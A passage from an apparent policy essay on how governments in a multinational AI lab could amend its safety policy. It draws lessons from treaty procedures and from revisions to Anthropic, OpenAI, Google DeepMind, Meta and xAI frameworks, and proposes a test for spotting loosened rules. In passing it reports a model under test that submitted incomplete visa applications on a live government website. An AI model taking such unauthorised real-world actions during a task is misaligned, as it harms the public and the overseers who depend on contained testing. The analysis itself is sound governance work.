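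Even the Montreal adjustment took about 16 times as long as OpenAI took to get from its warning about Astra to the release. A council working at that speed could not have supervised the events of summer 2026 as they happened.

But much of the time that treaty changes took was waiting required by the rules. When nobody objects to a change to the chemical weapons schedules, the procedure can take about 360 days: up to 90 for the council to examine the proposal, 90 for objections, and 180 before the change takes effect. The waiting periods give dozens of governments time to consult their ministries, pass laws and warn their industries.

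A multinational lab would need much less of this. Its safety policy would bind one organisation, whose staff could start following a new rule the day after the vote. Member governments could keep permanent delegates at the lab, so nobody would have to wait for an annual conference. If outside reviewers had a week to assess a proposed change and the delegates then had two weeks to consult their governments and vote, the process would take 21 days.

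For Astra, the 21 days could not have started on 7 August, because OpenAI had not yet built the safeguards that a council would have needed to assess. If they had started on 1 September, when OpenAI had its evidence together, the vote would have come on 22 September, 19 days after the actual release. That delay is less than half of the six weeks by which Anthropic chose to postpone its next training run, and about a fifth of the three-month lead that Raschka's estimate suggests a closed lab might have. But no group of governments has shown that it can reliably decide such questions in three weeks, so a founding agreement should not assume that the delegates always will.

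### Starting earlier

Governments could also start before a model makes a decision necessary. OpenAI published its Critical threshold in April 2025 but did not specify the safeguards until Astra, almost 16 months later. Governments could have completed the Montreal procedure in that time, but not the chemical weapons procedure.

An early answer might not have been very good, since a safeguard standard from 2025 would not have drawn on the Hugging Face break-in, from which OpenAI learned a lot about isolating its own research systems. Still, a council could have settled questions that did not depend on the details, such as which work must stop, who may restart it, and what evidence of safety they would need. The members of a joint lab could require the director to propose safeguards for the next threshold within, say, six months of setting it. If the safeguards were still unspecified when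 a model reached that threshold, the halt would apply.

Anthropic's reason for dropping a similar promise was that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. This is a better argument against settling the tests early than against deciding early who can authorise more training.

### What separates the fast procedures from the blocked one

Governments can move quickly when they have already agreed on what can be changed. Members of the Montreal Protocol can adjust the timetable for a chemical that the treaty already controls, but adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In October 2016, they agreed to add HFCs, powerful greenhouse gases that had replaced many of the older chemicals. The amendment took effect in January 2019, but the US did not ratify it until October 2022. A joint lab's founding agreement could similarly let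 the council change any threshold in the areas the agreement already covers, such as cyber and biological weapons, without new approval from national parliaments.

SOLAS offers the clearest evidence on ratification. Under the 1960 convention, an amendment took effect only after two thirds of the members had accepted it. Governments adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none ever came into force under that rule, mostly because governments neglected to accept them. Under the 1974 convention, amendments take effect unless enough members object, and they have since done so regularly. The subject and most of the countries stayed the same, so the change of rule probably explains much of the difference.

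Tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as consent, suits rules that add protection because a slow government can't delay them. A multinational lab could use it to confirm a director's provisional tightening but require actual votes for loosening, since the 60-day rule for American nuclear plants suggested that silence is a bad default for removing protection.

The possibility of a vote also matters, even when nobody calls one. The changes on HCFCs and nerve agents both passed by consensus, but in each case a government that refused to agree risked losing a vote, which gave it a reason to bargain. Russia, for example, got some of its own chemicals onto the schedules. A government that blocks the listing of chrysotile faces no such risk and can refuse at every conference. The closely related Stockholm Convention on long-lasting pollutants allows a three-quarters vote, and in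 2015 its members used one to list the wood preservative pentachlorophenol over India's objections.

A standing scientific panel can save time only if governments can act on its advice without everyone's consent. The Montreal Protocol has expert panels that assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, so member governments rarely have to start by arguing over the facts. The Rotterdam Convention has a scientific committee too, but its advice on chrysotile has not helped, because acting on it requires consensus among the member governments.

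What countries stand to gain or lose may matter more than any of these rules. The Montreal Protocol has a fund that pays developing countries for the cost of switching, and by 2007 companies already sold substitutes for many uses of HCFCs. Chrysotile producers were offered nothing comparable. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of the rules from that of the money, and a lab whose members expected very different gains from a powerful model could stall even under a good voting rule. The US would have a veto under Forethought's treaty, which would put it in much the same position as each of the objectors at Rotterdam.

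Governments can write guidance quickly when it isn't binding. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the US response in October after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's new AI task force demanded that developers disclose such incidents immediately. Within days it held its first formal meeting and put an official in charge of designing a reporting process. The day after that meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA issued guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

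The guidance has ten practices, from technical controls on AI agents to notifying the government, and its drafters expected the details to keep changing as new technical solutions appeared. It came less than two weeks after President Trump announced the task force, although the agencies may well have started drafting earlier. It is a useful model for the technical documents beneath a safety policy. It is weak evidence of how quickly several governments could agree on a binding threshold, because only one government was involved and developers are free to ignore it.

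Speed also depends on whether a government wants to act, which a faster procedure would not change. Condon reports that in the week of OpenAI's second pause, President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, but then told reporters that the US would not be "putting on brakes".

### Where the comparison with treaties breaks down

A chemical such as asbestos or a nerve agent stays the same during the 20 months a government might need to decide whether it is dangerous. An AI lab would have replaced its model several times in that period. OpenAI, for example, issued documentation for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, 53 days after it released Astra. A treaty-style procedure could therefore work for a threshold that describes an ability in general terms, but not for rules about a particular model or test.

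Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than it is for the environmental treaties, whose panels publish their assessments. Some of the evidence that Astra was dangerous was working attacks on software flaws that nobody had yet fixed. OpenAI was still reporting two of the flaws to the software's maintainers when it published its results. Sending that evidence to nine governments would increase the chance of a leak, and some of them have intelligence agencies that might want to exploit the flaws before they are fixed.

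A lab could let a small group of cleared experts from the member states examine the evidence on its premises and report a conclusion to the council. The delegates would then vote on a summary and would need a good deal of trust in whoever wrote it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since its inspectors handle confidential information from governments and companies. But its schedules of controlled chemicals are public, so the members knew exactly which chemicals they were voting to add.

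The chemical weapons case also suggests that a general ban should apply while governments are still deciding on specific rules. Using a Novichok agent as a weapon was illegal before 2019 because the convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a schedule. Adding the agents to the schedules brought them under the rules on declarations and inspections, so the 20-month delay left a gap only in monitoring.

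A multinational lab's founding agreement could include a similar general ban, for instance on continuing to train a model unless the lab can show that its risk is tolerable. The ban would apply even if no existing threshold covered a new danger, and it would give governments more time to write a better threshold. But it would be vague, and the director would usually interpret it first, as OpenAI did with its promise to halt.

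## Can a loosening be told from a correction? Amendment rules tested on real changes

If loosening a multinational lab's safety policy takes a vote and tightening it doesn't, somebody has to be able to tell whether a change loosens or tightens it. A simple test is to compare what the two versions let the lab do. A reviewer lists every action the old policy permitted and the situation in which it permitted it, such as releasing, with only basic monitoring in place, a model that scored 60% on a hacking test. The reviewer then makes the same list for the new policy.

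A change is a loosening if the new list of permitted actions contains everything on the old one and more, and a tightening if it contains only part of the old one. If each list has items the other lacks, the change is mixed. If the lists are identical, only the wording has changed. The comparison also covers duties, because a duty to publish a report forbids going ahead without publishing one.

This permitted-actions test shows whether a change loosens or tightens a rule, but not whether the change is good. A correction makes a rule serve its purpose better, and many corrections are also loosenings. Anthropic's longer testing interval may well have been both. An asymmetric rule therefore can't exempt corrections from a vote, and can only give governments the chance to recognise a good one and approve it.

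The test can catch changes that a developer never mentioned. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could not keep up with the required safety procedures. From October 2024, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could instead approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance". This was a loosening because the company could still pause but no longer had to. The interim measures might have been just as safe, but the people judging that would have been the ones who wanted to go ahead. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found no mention of the change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Sixteen months after the change, the company openly dropped what was left of the commitment.

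### Checking one clause at a time

A policy permits an action only if the action breaks none of its clauses. Loosening one clause may therefore make no difference if another clause still forbids the same action. But if no clause loosens, the policy can't loosen. A clause-by-clause check will therefore raise some false alarms but shouldn't miss a loosening, as long as the checker fills in the current definitions and exceptions each time. A new definition of "novice", for example, changes every clause that uses the word.

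Zhu's study comes closest to testing this method. It traces individual commitments through twelve revisions at seven developers and codes the direction of each change. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 54 weakened the commitment in some respects and strengthened it in others. Zhu counted these as weakenings, much as the American rule for nuclear emergency plans would. Eleven of the twelve revisions weakened at least one commitment and strengthened at least one other, so applying the test to whole documents would nearly always give the answer "mixed".

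Zhu's headline finding is that 75% of the changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. That figure excludes 173 new commitments, which count as tightenings under the permitted-actions test. Including them lowers the share of loosenings to a little under half.

Coders seem to agree fairly easily on the direction of a change. Two AI models separately coded a sample and matched Zhu's codes for the type of change at 0.92, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is encouraging for an asymmetric rule, but every coder other than Zhu was a version of Claude working from rules Zhu wrote. A council would want some human lawyers to try the coding.

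Finding the changes is the bigger problem. Where a developer published an account of its revision, the account omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, it mentioned the general area but did not make clear what had changed or in which direction. Microsoft, for instance, went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every twelve months, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Developers failed to clearly announce 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The share was highest, at 78%, for changes to governance, which include changes to who decides.

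A council that relied on the director's summary would therefore miss a lot. A marked-up copy helps, and Anthropic now publishes one for most revisions, but it marks a corrected comma and a weakened safeguard the same way. Zhu proposes that developers be required to list each material change and its direction. Under the EU's code of practice, developers need only provide a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The founders of a multinational lab could adopt Zhu's list and add a rule that any loosening left off it has no effect, which would give the director a strong reason to make the list complete.

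### Wording that defeats the test

Under its current policy, Anthropic recommends that developers of the most capable models make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It also promises to make such an argument itself when it has a clear lead. Nobody can say what this standard permits without knowing who will judge the argument. Anthropic acknowledges that one actor's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

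METR and Anthropic have already disagreed in this way about whether the evidence showed a very low risk from automated research. If releasing Claude Opus 4.6 had depended on a strong argument about that risk, Anthropic would have counted the release as permitted, and METR might not have.

Replacing a definite requirement with a vague one usually counts as a mixed change, because a strict judge would permit less than before and a lenient judge would permit more. Governments should probably treat it as a loosening, since the lab's own staff will nearly always be the first to judge whether the requirement is met. In December 2025, xAI's standard for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. That threshold was undemanding, but anybody could check whether a model met it. By June 2026, the company referred instead to "systemic risk acceptance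 criteria".

Vague wording can also distract from a clearer change beside it. Google DeepMind once had a threshold for a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially, with double the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version dropped the figure and compared progress with "historical rates". It is hard to say whether that loosened the threshold, because "substantially" could mean more or less than double. But the company also dropped the word "can", which clearly loosened the threshold, because a model that could have this effect but hasn't yet had it no longer counts. Google DeepMind's announcement described its definitions as "sharpened".

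A lab can't avoid vague words altogether, because nobody yet knows how to write a precise rule for a model that might deceive its testers. It could make those words more definite by keeping precedents. The founders could name the body that judges whether an argument is strong and require it to record every argument it accepts or rejects. Accepting an argument clearly weaker than one it had previously rejected would then count as an amendment and go to the governments.

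### Why a grade is a poor detector

Governments can't simply assume that a fall in a policy's grade means the policy has been loosened. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a scheme with seven criteria, 21 indicators and six possible grades. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria for the non-profit SaferAI. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy came top with 34%, one percentage point ahead of OpenAI's, and the median was 18%. They did not score version 3.0, which came out after their assessment period, so their figures don't show whether Anthropic's largest revision raised or lowered its grade.

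Even a full set of scores would be hard to use. A company could drop a promise to pause, add several reporting duties and end up with a higher average. Stelling and colleagues also score whether a policy contains a commitment, not the commitment's quality, and they point out that a company could earn credit for defining a threshold that is too high. Raising a threshold might therefore leave the score unchanged.

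Graders also disagree about companies. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The scores differ mainly because SaferAI graded only the text of the policies, while other graders also count things like safety research and the documentation of individual models. Both approaches are reasonable, but only a grade based on the text is relevant to judging an amendment.

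Outsiders who looked closely at version 3.0 also came to different conclusions. GovAI was fairly positive, Mowshowitz saw broken promises, and Zhu counted 56 weakened commitments, 4 strengthened and 26 added. These views are mostly compatible, because GovAI gave a lot of weight to the additions, particularly the risk reports, while Zhu counted each one equally.

Stelling and colleagues cite Anthropic's revision as evidence that companies can change their policies transparently, because Anthropic published extensive reasoning. But Zhu found that this account, at over 14,000 words, clearly identified only 28 of the 86 material changes and did not touch on 27 of them. Anthropic seems to have explained its main decision thoroughly and left out many of the smaller ones. Such an account helps governments decide whether they agree with the main decision, but they would need a full list of changes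 to know what else they were approving.

### Weakening a policy without amending it

A lab can also become less strict without changing its policy, by ignoring a threshold that a model has crossed. The blogger thezvi expects every frontier lab to either do this or modify the threshold when a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He doesn't think labs are reckless, because he also expects them to act on an obviously risky model that hasn't crossed a threshold. But he wants them to honour thresholds even when doing so seems silly, and to face a much higher bar for loosening a rule while a decision under it is pending. That seems right for a multinational lab, whose members will have joined relying on the written rules.

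Developers sometimes change a framework's text without changing its version number. Zhu found nine files replaced this way, most with trivial edits. In March 2025, however, Meta removed the words "match or" from a statement of which models its framework covered, so a model had to exceed existing capabilities to be covered. A member government that had saved the earlier file would have had no reason to check for changes.

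A lab's choice of tests matters just as much. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased model called Model 2. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on a measure of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. On the company's general capability index, it was only about 1.5 points ahead, which he equates to roughly a month of progress. The improvement would look small to staff who relied on the index and large to staff who relied on the other measure, and they could use either without an amendment.

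Tests that models have outgrown cause a different problem. Once every new model scores near the top, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. If the lab must show that a model is safe, an outgrown test should lead to more safeguards, but if the lab only has to act on proof of danger, the model can pass without them.

The Next Web reports that the clearest of Anthropic's tests of research ability no longer register gains. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. That may have been the right rating, but it rested more on judgement than before, and the wording of the threshold did not reflect this. Founders could require that when a test stops distinguishing between models, the lab must treat the threshold as crossed until it has a replacement test. This strict rule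 would give the lab's scientists a strong reason to build new tests early.

### The filters that were off for eleven months

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the biological-weapons filters on its contractor platforms. This is the clearest case of a safeguard weakening without an amendment to the policy. Contractors generated about 133 million exchanges during the gap, and most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models as well as rate fixed sets of answers.

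Since 2024, Anthropic's policy had allowed lighter safeguards for internal testing and for sufficiently trusted users, if the company combined access controls with monitoring. Both seem to have failed on the platforms, because the logs were off and the vendors' vetting was poor. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, most easily one testing the models for weaknesses.

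After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed a second failure on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. That model was available this way without the filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any model weights.

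Anthropic says the missing filters were very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. But no amendment in its change log switched off a protection against biological weapons for so many people. None of the proposed rules would have given governments anything to vote on. Governments and the director would have gone on believing that the filters were running.

Inspection would help more than voting. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance roughly once a year, but the review covers procedures, not outcomes, so it might easily miss a wrong setting. Each week, inspectors at a joint lab could send requests known to be dangerous through every route into its models and check that the filters blocked them. They would need a complete list of the routes, including any the lab had overlooked.

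AI reviewers may also help. Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft risk report was misleading. The model's review took 24 minutes and described the section it covered as largely faithful, but part of it as too reassuring. The review noted that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some tests had leaked into the training data, which can make a test easier without anyone noticing. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The speed is attractive, but a council shouldn't rely on a lab's own model to check the lab.

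### Six changes under four rules

In the two tables below, the author applies four amendment rules to six changes that AI companies made, as if a multinational lab had made them. The author assumes that a mixed change needs the same approval as a loosening, and that the layered policy keeps test schedules in the scientists' technical documents.

| Change | Result of the test | Governments approve all material changes | Leadership amends and publishes | Only loosening needs approval | Layered policy |
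|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer testing interval, 2024 | Loosening | Governments | Leadership | Governments | Scientists |
| OpenAI's rival clause, 2025 | Loosening | Governments | Leadership | Governments | Governments |
| Anthropic's insider footnote, 2025 | Loosening | Governments | Leadership | Governments | Governments |
| Anthropic's dropped promise to pause, 2026 | Loosening | Governments | Leadership | Governments | Governments, by amending the treaty |
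| Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, 2026 | Mixed | Governments | Leadership | Governments | Governments |
| Google DeepMind's tracked capability levels, 2026 | Tightening | Governments | Leadership | Leadership | Leadership |

Each rule lets either governments or people inside the lab decide, so the likely mistakes depend mainly on who decides.

| Change | What they would have had to know | Likely delay or error if governments decide | Likely error if the lab decides |
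|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | How fast models improve between tests, and how much work each round takes | Extra rounds of testing during the wait, and a vote on what is largely a staffing question | Too long a gap, chosen just after missing a deadline |
| Rival clause | What rivals' models can do and how well protected they are | Approval out of fear of a military rival | Matching a careless rival in a series of small steps |
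| Insider footnote | Which staff could copy the weights, and who might recruit them | A launch about two weeks late | A weaker standard, chosen to protect the launch date |
| Promise to pause | Whether safeguards will be ready in time, and whether rivals would also stop | Months for a vote, perhaps years for a treaty amendment | Dropping the promise because it is about to be expensive |
| Novel-weapons threshold | Whether scarce specialists are the main barrier to making such a weapon | Unnecessary restrictions while the old wording stays in force | Wording that happens to clear the lab's current models |
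| Tracked capability levels | Which less severe risks deserve early attention | A useful protection arrives late | Little, unless the new levels prove hard to remove |

In five of the six cases, requiring approval only for loosening gives the same decider as requiring it for every change. Six hand-picked changes prove very little, but they fit the earlier finding that seven of Anthropic's eight revisions loosened something. Requiring approval only for loosening would save governments much less work than its supporters might expect, unless the lab split its revisions into parts.

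Splitting would help some revisions far more than others. On Zhu's count, Meta could have put 70 of its 81 changes into effect immediately in 2026 and sent 11 to a vote. For version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, 30 of the 86 changes could have gone ahead and 56 would have needed approval. Holding 56 separate votes would be impractical, so the lab would have to group those changes by subject. A director might also refuse to split a revision. Anthropic offered its risk reports partly to make up for the promise it was dropping, and a director there could hold the reports back until the governments agreed to the rest of the revision.

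The insider footnote is the only case in which a short wait would clearly have hurt. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 eight days after changing the footnote. If governments had taken 21 days to vote, and the lab could not meet the old standard in the meantime, the release would have been 13 days late. That short delay would be worth it to have someone else check a security standard just before it first applies. The delay would have been much longer if the vote had taken as long as a change to the Montreal Protocol.

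There was more time to decide on the promise to pause. Anthropic dropped it in February, and in August it still estimated that its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. A five-month vote could therefore have finished before the company crossed its new research threshold, although its models were already close to the lower threshold in the old policy. The layered policy does worst on this change. If the founders put a promise to pause in the treaty, nine parliaments might have to ratify any change, and a badly designed promise could stay in force for years. They could instead put the principle in the treaty and the conditions for a pause in the annex, where a vote is enough to change them. The layered policy does best on the testing interval, which it leaves to the people who run the tests.

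The choice of decision-maker would probably have mattered most for the novel-weapons threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic changed the test from whether a model could "significantly help" attackers (the wording *CB Threat Models* reproduces) to whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, according to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that its models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

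Anthropic's models might not have crossed the old line, which required a worse weapon. But Anthropic's description of those models is uncomfortably close to the words it had removed three months earlier. The new wording may still be better. Thezvi considers the shortage of experts a reasonable main concern, but worries about looking only at that route to a weapon. A council could have asked for biologists' views on this point, and for a statement of whether any existing model would cross the old line but not the new one. Anthropic's one-line explanation would have been enough under a rule that let the leadership amend and publish.
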